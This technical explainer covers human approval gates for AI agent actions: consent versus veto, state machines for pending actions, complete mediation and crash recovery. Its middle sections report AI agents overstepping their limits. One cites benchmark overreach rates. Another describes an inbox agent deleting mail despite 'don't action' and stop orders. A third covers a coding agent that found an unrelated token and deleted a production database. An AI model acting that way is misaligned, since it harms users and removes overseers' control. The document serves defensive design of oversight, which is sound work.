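# Human approval gates for automated actions: design, expiry, revocation and testing

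## What an approval gate is and what it promises

An approval gate holds an automated system's action until someone with the authority to decide allows or refuses it. Banks and armed forces have long used similar checks between people, called maker-checker and the two-person rule. Many gates now control the actions of AI agents, programs in which a language model chooses the next step and other software carries it out. These agents can pay out money and write to customers, and some of their actions are irreversible. *Reframing LLM Agent Security as an Agent-Human Interaction Problem* (2026), a survey of fifteen agent systems, finds that approval during the run is the only kind of control that pauses the agent and leaves the decision to a person. Most of the fifteen systems request approval for one command or one call at a time.

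A hypothetical shop uses an AI agent to handle complaints. A customer writes that a parcel arrived broken. The agent reads the record of order 1042, which is at version 7 (the shop's database raises the number with every change), and proposes a $500 refund. The shop's rules require a supervisor to approve the refund.

The *action* is the whole proposal, including its target and all its arguments. In this example it is a refund of $500 on order 1042, and a refund of $400 on the same order would be a different action. The action's *effect* is the change it makes outside the agent, here $500 leaving the shop's account. The proposal is *pending* while it waits for a decision. The supervisor is the *approver*, and her recorded decision to allow this one refund is the *approval*. The payment service that moves the money is a *protected service*, meaning a component that makes the effect happen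 and can also refuse it.

The *commit point* is the moment after which nobody can withhold an action's effect. *Stop Means Stop* (Khan, 2026), a study of the pause and stop functions in software for building agents, places it where the tool can no longer revoke the action by itself, for example once it has handed an e-mail over for delivery or sent the request that captures a payment. On Khan's definition, an agent that has looked up an order, worked out the refund and submitted it to the gate has not yet executed anything. The gate has to hold the refund before the commit point, because if a reviewer rejects it later, the most anyone can do is ask for the money back.

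### How an agent comes to act

A language model cannot pay anyone. As Anthropic's *How tool use works* explains, the model never runs anything on its own. It emits a structured request that names a tool and supplies the arguments, and a surrounding program runs the operation. For the refund, the steps go like this:

1. The shop's program sends the model the customer's message and a list of available tools, one of which issues refunds.
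2. The model replies with a request to use that tool, with order 1042 and $500 as arguments.
3. The program runs the tool, which calls the payment service.
4. The program sends the result back to the model, which either asks for another tool or writes its final answer.

OpenAI's *Function calling* describes much the same loop and includes refunds for lost orders among its examples of tools. A gate fits between the model's request and the program's execution of it. In OpenAI's guide to approvals, a developer marks a tool that cancels orders as needing approval. The model can still decide to cancel an order, but the run then pauses until a person approves or rejects the cancellation. LangGraph, a widely used framework for building agents, has a similar function. According to its maker, LangChain, LangGraph saves the state of the work and waits indefinitely for an outside response.

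A gate inside the shop's program comes too late for some tools. Anthropic runs web searches and certain other tools on its own servers, and the operation has usually finished by the time the shop's program sees the request. A model may also ask for several tools in one turn, and OpenAI advises developers to assume that it will. The agent might request a refund and, in the same turn, a message telling the customer that the money is on its way. If the refund waits for approval while the message runs in parallel, the message is a *sibling action*. OpenAI offers a setting that limits the model to one call per turn, which prevents sibling actions within that turn.

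A developer could also instruct the model to ask before it pays, which may often work but isn't a gate. In 20 of 100 runs of a cancellation task that Khan tested, Claude Sonnet 4.6 looked up the relevant information and then answered without requesting the consequential action. Khan counts this as useful behaviour but not as a stop, because nothing enforced it in the other 80 runs.

The supervisor's click doesn't move any money either. *Guarded Commits* (Bindschaedler, Kossmann and colleagues, 2026) describes how agents separated approval from execution. Before agents, the person who approved a change to a shared code base typically also held the credential that let the change in. Now the agent's process may hold the credential while the reviewer looks at the change on another screen, and the change can go in whether or not the reviewer agreed. A log entry that "Alice approved" doesn't fix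 this, because it doesn't identify what she approved. The paper's design gives the credential only to a component that checks the approval record against the pending action just before the commit point. At the shop, this would mean that the agent can't pay by itself, and that the component in front of the payment refuses any refund without a matching approval.

### Consent and veto

The question of how much a machine may do before it must ask is older than language models. Sheridan and Verplank (1978), in *Human and Computer Control of Undersea Teleoperators*, studied vehicles and manipulator arms that an operator works from a distance, and how to divide the job between operator and computer. Their ten levels of automation became the standard scale. In the shortened form that Sheridan published with two other researchers, Parasuraman and Wickens, in 2000, it runs roughly as follows:

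1. The computer gives no help, and the person does everything.
2. The computer lays out all the options.
3. It narrows them to a few.
4. It recommends one.
5. It carries out its recommendation if the person approves.
6. It leaves the person a limited time to veto, then acts.
7. It acts, and always reports afterwards.
8. It acts, and reports if someone asks.
9. It acts, and reports if it sees fit.
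10. It decides and acts without regard to the person.

An approval gate is level 5, where an action waits for consent. Level 6, where the action goes ahead unless someone vetoes it in time, can look almost identical on a screen, with the same refund and the same two buttons. The two behave differently only when nobody presses either button. If the supervisor is at lunch, a level 5 system holds the $500 refund until she comes back, while a level 6 system with a ten-minute veto window sends it while she is away. A veto keeps work moving when nobody is at the desk, which may well be worth an occasional mistake if the shop can easily undo the action. But it protects the shop only if the approver is present, sees the notice and reacts in time. A system that holds an action and then approves it automatically when a timer runs out is a veto system, even if its maker sells it as an approval gate.

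Newer documents make the same distinction in different terms. *Guideline for Trustworthy Artificial Intelligence* (2023), a catalogue for assessing AI applications, defines a "human-in-the-loop" system as one that cannot complete any task unless a person operates it or gives confirmation, and a "human-on-the-loop" system as one that normally works by itself but lets a person step in.

Shneiderman (2020), in *Human-Centered Artificial Intelligence*, reprints the scale but calls it "mind-limiting", because a single line from human control to computer control implies that more of one must mean less of the other. Shneiderman treats them as two separate dimensions and wants designs that score high on both. An earlier refinement, which Shneiderman also cites, splits automation into gathering information, analysing it, choosing an action and executing it. The refund agent does the first three without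 help, and the supervisor controls only the execution. A single level therefore describes such an agent poorly, and it is more useful to ask about the level for each kind of action.

*PegasusAI Studio* (2026) shows this in a working system where AI agents help build scientific workflows. The system has three settings: "assist", where the agent only proposes actions; "approve", where it acts but needs confirmation for riskier steps; and "autopilot", where it never asks for confirmation. The default is "approve". Under that setting, the agent can edit files in the user's project directories without asking, but it must ask before writing elsewhere in the home directory or submitting any workflow.

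### The four promises

Software that offers a pause rarely specifies what the pause guarantees. Khan infers the guarantee from function names, documentation and practitioners' advice to one another. LangChain's documentation, for instance, refers to pausing "graph execution", which a reader will take to mean the whole workflow and not one branch of it. Khan argues that someone who writes "require approval before issuing a refund" means that the refund will not happen until they approve it, and isn't thinking about how a program schedules parallel work.

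One can object that no vendor ever signed up to this. Khan grants it: the contract is an implied one, and whether a given shortfall is a bug or a design choice is for the maintainers to say. The person relying on the gate ends up in the same place either way. The contract has four clauses:

1. Nothing gated happens while the decision is pending.
2. A refused action never happens.
3. After the run resumes, an approved action happens at most once.
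4. Once someone has observed that the run has stopped, through cancellation or a timeout, it has no further effects.

Suppose the shop has put both refunds and customer messages behind the gate, and the agent requests one of each in the same turn. The program pauses the refund and shows it to the supervisor. While she reads, the message goes out: "We have refunded your $500." No money has moved, but sending the message has already broken the promise about pending decisions, which Khan words to cover a pause of any length. The agent can still read the delivery record during the pause, because a lookup has no outside effect and the shop never gated it.

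A broken refusal is easier to spot. The supervisor presses Refuse and the $500 reaches the customer anyway, perhaps because the payment left before she decided, or because the agent submitted the same refund again and the second attempt went through. Deng, Lu and colleagues (2026), in *Auditable Authorization for LLM Agents*, call the duty to prevent this "refusal safety". Under their definition, a forbidden effect is a breach even if someone later reverses it, so taking the money back the next morning does not repair the failure.

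The limit of one effect per approval matters because programs crash and restart. Suppose the supervisor approves a $500 refund and the payment service pays it, but the shop's program crashes before recording the payment. On restart, the program finds an approved refund with no recorded payment and pays again, so $1,000 has gone out on an approval for $500. Some frameworks make this kind of *replay* more likely by design, because they resume a paused step by running it again from the beginning.

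The promise about stopping takes effect when the supervisor sees that the run has stopped. Suppose she suspects fraud and cancels the agent's whole run. Her screen shows that the run has ended, but two seconds later a background thread that was already preparing the payment completes it. That payment breaks the promise, but it wouldn't have if it had committed between her click and the confirmation.

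These are demanding promises, and Khan found that none of six widely used frameworks kept all of them.

### The duty to finish approved work

All four clauses are prohibitions, so a gate that blocked every action would satisfy them, and the customer with the broken parcel would never get any money. Khan deliberately limits the contract to safety. Deng and colleagues add *bounded authorization completeness*, which requires every approved action that is still authorised, feasible and within its conditions to finish within a set horizon. In their tests of language models, the horizon was 10 or 18 turns.

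The bookkeeping behind this is simple. Let $\tau$ be the record of everything that has happened so far, $A_{\text{latest}(\tau)}$ the actions that the most recent decision authorises, and $\text{done}(\tau)$ the actions that evidence shows to be complete. What the system still owes is

$$P(\tau) = A_{\text{latest}(\tau)} \setminus \text{done}(\tau),$$

the authorised actions minus the finished ones. If the supervisor approves the refund but refuses a $50 voucher that the agent proposed alongside it, the refund stays in $P(\tau)$ until the money has moved. The voucher never enters it. The system must finish the one and keep the other from happening, and success at either says nothing about the other.

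Deng and colleagues illustrate this with two deliberately simple systems, each run on approved and refused versions of the same 100 cases. The system that always abstained prevented all 100 forbidden effects but completed none of the approved work, so it would get a perfect score on a test that covered only refusals. The system that always executed completed all 100 approved actions but also caused all 100 forbidden effects.

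For the refund, a breach of this duty would probably go unnoticed. If the program restarts five minutes after the supervisor approves the refund, it may lose the refund from its to-do list. Her screen still shows an approval, so she has no reason to check again. The agent might instead ask her to approve the refund a second time, which is less harmful but still leaves the customer waiting.

Sometimes it is right to ask for approval again. Suppose a supervisor approves a $500 payment on order 1042 when the record is at version 7. A colleague then refunds $200 by telephone, and the record is now at version 8. The payment service could still send the $500, but the approval is *stale* because the supervisor gave it on the facts of version 7. Deng and colleagues distinguish whether an action can execute, which depends on feasibility, from whether it should, which depends on current consent. They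 record a justified second request as unfinished work, and distinguish it from a plain omission.

The four promises and the duty to finish don't require anyone to answer a request for approval. The duty begins when an action is approved, and Khan leaves it to the approver and the surrounding software to make sure a decision is made. A refund can therefore stay pending for a month without violating the promises or the duty.

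### What a gate cannot promise

Suppose the parcel was never broken. The customer lied, the supervisor believed the story, and the payment service sent $500 once, after her approval. The gate has worked as promised, and the shop has still lost the money. Khan excludes from the contract the quality of the human decision, whether a person can judge correctly in the time available, and whether a steady stream of requests dulls their attention. The gate does ensure that if the supervisor refuses, the payment isn't sent.

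Khan's contract also depends on the recorded approval having come from her. Whoever installs the gate must ensure this separately, for example by authenticating the channel that carries decisions. The gate also cannot recall an approved payment after releasing it. If the supervisor changes her mind while the request is on its way to the bank, the shop needs another way to recover the money.

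## Choosing which actions wait and where the gate stands

An approval gate affects only the actions placed behind it. Its builder must decide which of the agent's actions will wait for a person and where to put the check between the model and the execution of those actions. Either choice can be wrong even when the other is right. In one of the two incidents below, the user had asked for the right action to wait, but the agent went ahead anyway.

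### Sorting the actions

Requiring approval for every action works poorly, because people who get too many requests start to approve them by reflex. *A Two-Dimensional Framework for AI Agent Design Patterns* (Huang and Zhou, 2026) describes a gate where the program first checks the rules that forbid an action, then the rules that allow it without a decision, and sends whatever is left to a person. With this order, a forbidden action stays forbidden even if a broad "allow" rule also matches it, and an action nobody foresaw goes to a person. Each "allow" rule is a *standing permission*, which lets later matching actions through without a new decision.

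Huang and Zhou classify actions by whether anyone can undo them and how much damage they could do. For a shop it is also worth asking who bears the harm and whether the agent has done this sort of thing before. A workable procedure goes like this:

1. List every effect the agent could cause, starting from the credentials within its reach. A password in a file that the agent can read counts, even if none of its tools uses it.
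2. Split any tool whose arguments change the answer. A $20 refund and a $500 refund may be the same call with a different number in it.
3. Forbid whatever the job never needs, and anything that would loosen the gate itself, such as raising the agent's own refund limit.
4. For the rest, ask who could undo the effect and how long they would have. If nobody could, hold the action unless the harm is trivial.
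5. Estimate the worst plausible harm from one action, then multiply it by the number the agent could perform before anyone noticed. One $10 voucher hardly matters, but 400 of them overnight cost $4,000, so an allowed action usually needs a cap on the total.
6. Hold sooner when the harm falls on customers or strangers, who had no say in the shop's use of an agent.
7. Hold anything new in kind or in scale until staff have reviewed a fair number of cases.

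For the invented shop, the result might look like this:

| Action | Can the shop undo it? | Plausible harm | Who bears it | New to the agent? | Decision |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Read the record of order 1042 | Nothing to undo | None outside the shop | Nobody | No | Allow |
| Send a fixed "we have your complaint" e-mail | No | Slight annoyance | Customer | No | Allow |
| Issue a $10 voucher | Until the customer spends it | $10 each | Shop | No | Allow, up to $200 a day |
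| Book a courier to collect the broken parcel | Until the courier sets out | $15 | Shop | Yes | Hold for now |
| Tell the customer that $500 is on its way | No | A false promise | Customer | No | Hold |
| Refund $500 on order 1042 | Only if the customer sends it back | $500 | Shop | No | Hold |
| Refund to an account that did not pay for the order | Rarely | The full price, perhaps to a thief | Shop and buyer | Yes | Forbid |
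| Delete an order record | Only from a backup | Lost evidence in a dispute | Shop and customer | Yes | Forbid |

The fixed e-mail goes out without approval, even though nobody can unsend it, because the stakes are low. The courier booking is cheap and easy to cancel, and needs approval only because the agent has never made one. After twenty bookings without a problem, the shop might change it to "allow".

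### Rules, scores and the model's judgement

The table is a set of fixed rules that anyone can read and test, and they give the same result every time. But a rule checks only the form of an action. If the threshold for holding a refund is $100, five refunds of $90 pass unless another rule adds them up. A rule also can't distinguish a refund the customer requested from an identical one the agent proposed after misreading a message. *Same Action, Different Justification* tests this with pairs of irreversible actions that share the same tool, target and parameters, where only one action in each pair came from a real user request. Keyword-based safeguards could not distinguish between the two.

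A risk score tries to weigh the circumstances. Suppose the agent gets a share $p$ of its proposals wrong, a wrong one costs the shop $L$, and a supervisor's review costs $c$ and catches every error. Holding the action then pays when

$$pL > c.$$

If $p$ is 2% and a review costs $2, an action should wait when more than $100 is at stake, because its expected loss is then greater than the cost of the review. The $500 refund has an expected loss of $10 and should wait, but a $10 voucher has an expected loss of only 20 cents and should go through without review.

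The same formula works badly for rare disasters. If the chance of a mistaken deletion of all order records is 1 in 100,000 and the damage is $100,000, the expected loss is only $1, so the deletion would run without approval. Nobody could have measured that chance, since the agent would need to have faced the choice hundreds of thousands of times. A score is most useful for ranking actions that the shop can undo and has seen often, after the fixed rules have dealt with the rest.

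The remaining method is to let the model decide when to request approval. A model can detect something odd in the customer's message, which a threshold can't, but it may not request approval when it should.

### How often agents overstep

Zhang, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Act on Your Behalf, Beyond Your Authorization*, measured what agents do when only their own judgement restrains them. They collected 44 real cases in which an agent had gone beyond its user's instruction, and from these built 286 tasks in ten areas, including travel, finance and office work. For each task they specified the instruction, what would count as finishing, and which actions would exceed the agent's authority. In one task, the user asks for help with a programming error and lets the agent consult a forum, but posting a reply from the user's account would exceed its authority.

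The test environment did not block the out-of-bounds action, and the agent could always finish the task without it. A simulated user answered questions and refused out-of-bounds proposals, but only if the agent contacted it. Zhang and colleagues ran every task in three agent frameworks with four models: Claude Sonnet 5, GPT-5.6 Sol, GLM 5.3 and Gemini 3.8 Flash. Each model did the tasks once with little reasoning and once with a lot, for a total of 6,864 runs. Another model judged the records, and a person who checked 100 of them agreed with its verdict on authority in 97.

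The agents exceeded their authority in 19.2% of the runs. The rate ranged from 10.5% for the best combination of model, effort and framework to 26.6% for the worst. More reasoning made no difference overall, with rates of 19.3% at low effort and 19.1% at high. In 91 matched pairs of tasks, agents overstepped in 17.9% of runs where the action did direct harm and 20.8% where it did not, a difference that may be chance. These results give builders little reason to expect that the model will stop on its own before dangerous actions.

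Agents consulted the user before finishing in 31.8% of runs. Claude Sonnet 5 did so most often, in 45.6% of its runs, and Gemini 3.8 Flash least often, in 8.3%. Agents still overstepped in 14.0% of the runs where they had asked something, compared with 21.6% of the runs where they had not. Asking may not explain the difference, because the agents chose when to ask and the two groups of runs may differ in other ways. Zhang and colleagues want studies with real users before anyone treats the link as causal.

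Zhang and colleagues read too much into their figure when they write that a user who delegates five tasks can expect the agent to go too far in one. They built the tasks from known failures and added some pressure to each, such as a vague instruction or a tempting item just outside the job, so the rate on ordinary errands could be much lower. Their count may also miss some cases, because it covers only actions they had listed beforehand, in runs limited to five minutes and 35 turns.

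The shop should let the agent ask for approval when a customer's story looks strange to the model, even if the table allows the action, but the agent may never release an action that the table holds.

### An instruction in the prompt

The easiest place to put a gate is in the prompt, but an instruction there doesn't guarantee that the agent will wait. In February 2026 Summer Yue, a director of alignment at Meta, was using OpenClaw, an open-source agent that ran on a computer in her home and had access to her e-mail. She asked it to suggest what to archive or delete in her inbox and added "don't action until I tell you to", according to Windows Central's *Meta's safety director handed OpenClaw AI agents the keys to her emails*. This had worked for weeks on a small test inbox, but on the real one the agent began deleting e-mails. Futurism's *Safety Last* quotes a plan from her screenshots to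 trash everything older than 15 February that wasn't on a keep list, followed by her orders to stop, which had no effect. She had to run to the computer and kill the processes.

Accounts differ on how much the agent deleted. Windows Central reports that it deleted hundreds of e-mails. Tom's Hardware's *AI tool OpenClaw wipes the inbox of Meta's AI Alignment director* says it started to wipe a whole personal inbox. Ahmed (2026), in *The world's largest tech gathering is talking about 'accountability laundering'*, reports that the researcher Kate Crawford told a trade fair in Barcelona in March that it had deleted the entire inbox. The entry in AI Incident Database's *Summer Yue* records only an attempt to delete. The cut-off date and the keep list fit a large partial deletion better than an empty inbox. Yue's posts, as Windows Central quotes them, do not make clear whether she recovered the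 messages.

Yue thought the cause was *compaction*, in which the program replaces a conversation with a summary when it grows too long for the model to take in at once. She believed the summary had left out her instruction. Someone else suggested that OpenClaw's settings files contained instructions to be proactive. She replied that she had removed every such line she could find but might have missed one, and that she hadn't worked that part out.

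Wang, Zhang and colleagues (2026) tested this explanation in *Lost in Context Compaction*. They gave an agent a similar inbox and Yue's condition, and compacted the conversation once it passed 100,000 tokens (word fragments). The agent deleted nothing before compaction in any of the 100 sessions. They then sent a scripted message telling it to carry on, without authorising any deletion, and it deleted e-mails in 30 sessions. The summary had kept the condition in only 25 sessions. The agent deleted e-mails in 2 of those, and in 28 of the 75 where the summary had omitted the condition.

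This makes Yue's explanation credible, though it can't show what happened on her machine. A more worrying result for builders is that the agent still deleted e-mails in 13 of 100 sessions when Wang and colleagues restated the condition straight after compaction. They also built a tool that stores such conditions separately and attaches them to every summary. It preserved over 90% of them, and in multiple-choice tests models then picked the compliant answer 93% to 96% of the time. That is a much better reminder, but a shop that used it for refunds would still depend on the model following the instruction.

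### The framework and the path around it

A gate in the agent framework, the program that runs the tools, doesn't depend on what is in the model's context. If OpenClaw's delete function had required a recorded approval, the program would have blocked the call even if the agent had lost Yue's instruction completely. The framework also has access to the conversation, so it can show the approver what the customer wrote. But it can check only the calls that pass through it, and even then some effects occur despite its pause. Many coding agents can use a command line to send requests to any service whose password they find.

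An agent did this to PocketOS, a small company whose software car-rental firms use for their bookings. The AI Incident Database dates the incident to 24 April 2026. Crane, in *An AI Agent Just Destroyed Our Production Data*, gives the founder's account. The agent was the coding tool Cursor, running Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6, and the events went as follows:

1. The agent was doing a routine job in the staging environment, a separate copy of the system for trying things out, when it hit a mismatch between credentials.
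2. It decided to fix this by deleting a storage volume at Railway, the company that hosted PocketOS's systems.
3. It searched for an access token, a string that works like a password, and found one in an unrelated file. Crane had created it for managing web addresses.
4. It sent Railway a single deletion request. The volume held the live customer database, and within nine seconds the database was gone.

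Instructions in the prompt had not helped here either. When asked for an explanation, the agent quoted a rule against running destructive commands in git, a tool for managing versions of code, unless the user requested them. A model's explanation is weak evidence of why it acted, but Crane confirms that the quoted rules were consistent with Cursor's instructions and his own. The rule named git commands, and the agent had used a different tool.

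Railway does not dispute that the check was missing. In the company's own account, *Your AI wants to nuke your database. Guardrails fix that*, Abdelwahab explains that a person who deleted a volume on Railway's website had 48 hours to undo it. The agent used the programming interface, where the same deletion took effect immediately and could not be undone.

Leib (2026), in *'Rogue' AI agent went haywire at tech company*, reports for ABC News that both Crane and Railway's chief executive, Jake Cooper, confirmed the recovery of PocketOS's data, which took about 30 minutes once the two had been in touch. Abdelwahab writes that the customer has all its data again, and Tom's Hardware's *Victim of AI agent that deleted company's entire database* (2026) describes the recovery as "apparently in full". Two earlier reports made the loss look permanent because they drew on Crane's first statements,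 when he had only a three-month-old backup to work from. Techzine reported that PocketOS could not fully recover the last few months of data, and The Indian Express' *'No warning, no confirmation'* described significant gaps. The later evidence is better because Crane and Cooper agree. The deletion still caused disruption, and Crane spent a day helping rental firms rebuild their bookings from payment records and e-mails.

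Crane and Abdelwahab still disagree about the backups and the token. Crane wrote that the backups had disappeared with the volume, while Abdelwahab writes that the deletion only made them look unavailable. Crane also complained that nobody could limit a Railway token by operation, environment or resource. Abdelwahab replies that Railway offered narrower tokens, some limited to one environment of one project, and that this token had the widest access available. He concedes that Railway's setup screens didn't make the choice obvious. Crane seems to be wrong about environments and resources. His complaint about operations has more support, since only one of the four kinds of access that Abdelwahab lists, the one for outside apps, comes with permissions for particular functions.

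### Every path to the effect

Railway lacked *complete mediation*, one of the principles for protecting information that the computer scientists Jerome Saltzer and Michael Schroeder listed in 1975. In an approval gate, it means that every path to an effect passes the check. One unguarded path is enough to defeat the gate, and an agent can find it without bad intent. The pressures in Zhang and colleagues' tasks include a proper route that takes more steps than an available shortcut.

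The shop can check its refund process for complete mediation by starting from $500 leaving the account and working backwards through every path that could have sent it. The agent's refund tool is the obvious path. Staff can also issue refunds on the payment company's website. A configuration file may hold a key that lets any program do the same, perhaps through a forgotten old version of the interface. A nightly job may pay every order marked "refund due", in which case an agent that can edit order records can pay out money without using a payment tool. The shop has to make each path require an approval or remove its ability to pay.

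All these paths meet at the protected service, which makes it the strongest place for the gate. The payment service can refuse an unapproved refund whether the request comes from the framework, a command line or a forgotten script. But the request contains only an amount and an account, with nothing about a broken parcel, and it may not show that an agent sent it. Railway's interface treated the agent's request like one from any automated script. In PegasusAI Studio, the scientific-workflow system, Thareja and colleagues have the agent submit jobs under the user's own identity. That keeps the agent within the user's privileges and shows whose agent acted, but the scheduler can't determine from the identity alone whether the scientist or the agent sent the job. The shop's agent should therefore have its own credential, so that the payment service can require approval for every refund requested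 with it.

Narrow credentials reduce the damage but don't replace approval. Sharma, Jiang and colleagues point out in *PAuth* that the usual permission schemes for online services authorise a type of operation, such as transfers, even when the user's task calls for only one transfer of $100 to Bob. Similarly, a token that can only issue refunds can still issue the wrong one. Abdelwahab recommends that agents connect through a newer Railway service with short-lived tokens and a fixed set of tools, and writes that an agent there cannot "go rogue". That holds only if no older, broader token has been left in a file, as one was at PocketOS.

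Railway fixed this by applying its website's 48-hour delay to deletions made through the programming interface. The delay postpones the commit point and gives people time to object, so it works as a veto. It would have saved PocketOS, where Crane raised the alarm within ten minutes, but not a company that noticed the deletion only after a long weekend. Crane instead wanted to require consent, through a confirmation that an agent cannot complete by itself. One of his examples is typing the volume's name, which an agent can do as easily as a person. Another is a text message to someone's phone, which is much better as long as the agent can't read it.

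A shop usually can't rewrite its payment company's software, but it can put a small service of its own in front of that software, as in the design by Bindschaedler and colleagues, and give only that service the payment key. The framework still pauses the run and shows the supervisor the complaint, and the prompt can still include an instruction not to propose refunds the shop would never pay. If both fail, the agent still can't send a refund request directly to the payment company, because it doesn't have the key.

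## Building the pause

Even if only the gate can send a refund request, it still needs a way to wait for the supervisor's answer. The answer may come in ten seconds or tomorrow afternoon, and the shop may restart its server or install a new version of the agent in the meantime. The gate therefore needs a saved record of each action's state and fixed rules for what may happen to it next. Programmers call these states and the permitted moves between them a *state machine*.

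### The states of one action

The refund is *proposed* when the agent's request reaches the gate, then *pending* until the supervisor's answer makes it *approved* or *refused*. It becomes *expired* if its time limit passes first, and *withdrawn* if someone takes back the request or the approval. It is *executing* from just before the gate sends the payment request until the gate records a reply, and *done* once the record shows that the money moved. If no reply arrives, its state is *outcome unknown*.

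| From | To | Who may trigger it | Condition |
|---|---|---|---|
| (new) | Proposed | Agent | It requests the refund |
| Proposed | Pending | Gate | The rules hold the action |
| Proposed | Approved | Gate | A standing permission covers it |
| Proposed | Refused | Gate | A rule forbids it |
| Pending | Approved or refused | Approver | She decides |
| Pending | Expired | Gate's clock | The time limit passes |
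| Pending | Withdrawn | Agent, or whoever is in charge of the run | Nobody needs the refund any more |
| Approved | Executing | Gate | A last check finds the approval still valid |
| Approved | Expired | Gate's clock | The time limit passes before execution |
| Approved | Withdrawn | Approver, or someone with authority over her | They take the approval back |
| Executing | Done | Gate | The payment service confirms the refund |
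| Executing | Approved | Gate | The payment service replies that it paid nothing |
| Executing | Outcome unknown | Gate | No reply arrives in time, or a restart finds none on record |
| Outcome unknown | Done | Gate or finance staff | The payment company's records show the refund |
| Outcome unknown | Approved | Gate or finance staff | The records show no refund, and none can still arrive |

The agent can only propose an action or withdraw it. The refused, expired, withdrawn and done states are final, so after a refund is refused, the agent must submit a new proposal and get a new decision to try again. Cloudflare's *How Code Mode works* describes a similar rule for Code Mode, in which a model writes short programs that call tools. A late approval cannot revive a run that has finished or that someone has rejected.

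The gate can enforce each move with a single conditional write. When the supervisor presses Approve, it asks the database to change the refund only if it is still pending:

```
UPDATE actions
SET state = 'approved', decided_by = 'supervisor'
WHERE id = 'refund-1042' AND state = 'pending'
```

If a colleague refused the refund a moment earlier, no row matches and her click changes nothing. This check works only if every copy of the shop's program uses the same database. The documentation of OpenClaw, the agent from the inbox incident, describes two approval managers that keep their requests in the memory of a single process. The first answer overrides later ones only within that process, and the managers keep the record of a decided request for 15 seconds.

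Pan and Hou (2026) also model tool use as a state machine in *Agent-First Tool APIs*. They conclude that no valid task can stall permanently, because every non-final state has a way out. This doesn't follow, because a pending refund has four ways out and will still wait forever if nobody answers and no timer is running.

### When nobody knows whether the money moved

Suppose the gate marks the refund as executing, sends the request and crashes before recording a reply. After the restart, the only evidence is a refund marked executing. The request may never have left the shop, or the $500 may already be in the customer's account.

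Any other state would be a guess. If the gate treats the refund as failed and tries again, the customer may get $1,000. If it marks the refund as done, the customer may get nothing and nobody will look into it. If it leaves the refund as executing, a lost payment looks the same as one in progress.

Temporal, a system for running long processes that must survive crashes, has the same gap. Temporal's *Activity Definition* explains that the system runs a step again if the program crashed just before reporting that step complete. *Activity Execution* adds that a task can also get lost on its way to the program, and that Temporal detects either failure only when a time limit runs out. The timeout doesn't show whether the step ran. Temporal guarantees that a step with retries will be "observed as completed exactly once", but the step may have run several times before that.

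Amazon's cloud business, AWS, offers a setting that comes close to an "outcome unknown" state. By default, its software runs an interrupted step again, according to AWS's *Idempotency and retries*. Under the "at most once" setting, the software first waits for confirmation that it has stored a start record. If it later finds that record without a result, it raises an error called StepInterrupted instead of repeating the step. The builder must also turn off retries, or the retry rule will run the step again anyway. Together, the two settings guarantee that the step runs at most once, not exactly once as AWS writes in one place, because a crash just after the start record is stored leaves a step that never ran. The shop's program should move the refund to "outcome unknown" when it gets a StepInterrupted error.

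Other designs lose this information. In Pan and Hou's state machine, a failure at any stage leads to the same error state, and recovery returns to a point before execution. Recovering this way is safe only if the protected service recognises a repeated request, and Pan and Hou require an *idempotency key* for tools that change data. This is an identifier sent with a request so that a repeat returns the first result instead of acting again. Cloudflare's Code Mode marks each call as "executing" before sending it and as "applied" after recording the result. If the host stops between the two steps, a later clean-up marks the whole run as an error, and staff would have to check the refund's own log entry to see that its outcome is in doubt.

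To find out whether the refund went through, the gate or the finance team looks it up in the payment company's records. If it is there, the action is done. If it is not, the first request may still be on its way, so the gate should return the refund to "approved" only when that request can no longer take effect. Cloudflare's *Rules of Workflows* recommends a similar look-up before any charge, because a payment processor may complete a charge even when the call seems to have failed. That look-up can also miss an earlier request that is still in transit.

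### What to save before the answer arrives

By the time the supervisor answers, the program that asked may no longer be running. Whatever carries on with the work needs to find the following in storage:

- the tool, the order number, the amount and every other argument, under an identifier for this one action;
- its state, with the time of each change and who made it;
- the facts the supervisor sees, including that order 1042 stands at version 7;
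- the identifiers of the run and of the model's request, so that her answer reaches the right place;
- the conversation so far and the results of finished steps;
- the version of the agent's code, instructions and tools;
- the deadline as a date and time, because a countdown held in memory disappears in a crash.

Frameworks save only some of this. According to Cloudflare, the pending action that Code Mode returns contains the run's identifier, the call's position in the run, the connector (the software that links to the outside service), the method and the arguments. It has no field for the order's version or for who may answer, so the shop would have to store those itself.

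The gate should save the pending refund before it notifies the supervisor, and save her decision before confirming it on her screen. It can still crash after saving the decision but before waking the agent, so a small job should check every minute or so for approved actions that haven't started. In Temporal's worked example, *Human-in-the-loop AI agent*, each decision carries a request identifier, and the program ignores any decision whose identifier doesn't match the pending request.

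A saved run can also contain data it shouldn't. In the Python version of OpenAI's Agents SDK, a toolkit for building agents, the saved state includes whatever data the application attached to the run. OpenAI's *Human-in-the-loop* advises builders to keep secrets out of that state. A payment key in a saved run would be another stray credential like the one at PocketOS.

If the shop updates the agent while the refund is waiting, the saved run may not work with the new code. OpenAI recommends storing a version marker with the state so the program can load it with matching code. The JavaScript edition of OpenAI's *Human-in-the-loop* suggests installing two versions of the SDK side by side. At approval, Code Mode needs every connector that was available at the start of the run, even ones the program never called.

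### Holding the process open

The simplest way to pause is to keep the program running while it waits for an answer. Its state stays in memory, so it has nothing to restore and repeats no code. This works well when the person is already at the screen. Cloudflare's *Human-in-the-loop patterns* gives minutes as the typical wait when an outside tool asks the user for input during a call.

Keeping a process running while it waits for approval works less well when the supervisor is busy. According to Cloudflare's *Limits*, a web request has no fixed time limit while the caller stays connected, but software updates can cut it off. After a disconnection, the program can keep working for at most 30 seconds. Jobs started by a timer or a queue get 15 minutes. If the process dies while waiting, no money moves, but the agent loses its place and the supervisor's approval can't resume the task.

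### Saving a checkpoint and rerunning the step

LangGraph divides an agent's work into steps, which it calls nodes, and saves the state between them. LangChain explains that a pause raises an exception, the mechanism programs normally use for errors. The exception stops the step partway through. When a person answers, LangGraph runs the step again from its first line. This time the pause returns the answer immediately and the code continues.

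Anything placed before the pause therefore runs twice. In this pseudocode, the shop has put the whole complaint into one step:

```
step handle_complaint:
    proposal = ask_model(complaint)
    send_email("We are reviewing your complaint.")
    answer = pause_for_approval(proposal)
    if answer == "approve":
        refund(order=1042, amount=proposal.amount)
```

On the first pass, the model proposes $500, the step e-mails the customer, and then it stops at the pause. When the supervisor approves, the step runs again from the start. It asks the model again, sends the same e-mail again, reaches the pause and receives "approve". The duplicate e-mail is only embarrassing, but if the model proposes $550 this time, the supervisor's approval of $500 releases $550 unless a later check compares the two amounts.

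The repair is to give each piece of work its own step and to leave the pause alone in one:

```
step propose:
    save proposal = ask_model(complaint)
step acknowledge:
    send_email("We are reviewing your complaint.")
step decide:
    save answer = pause_for_approval(proposal)
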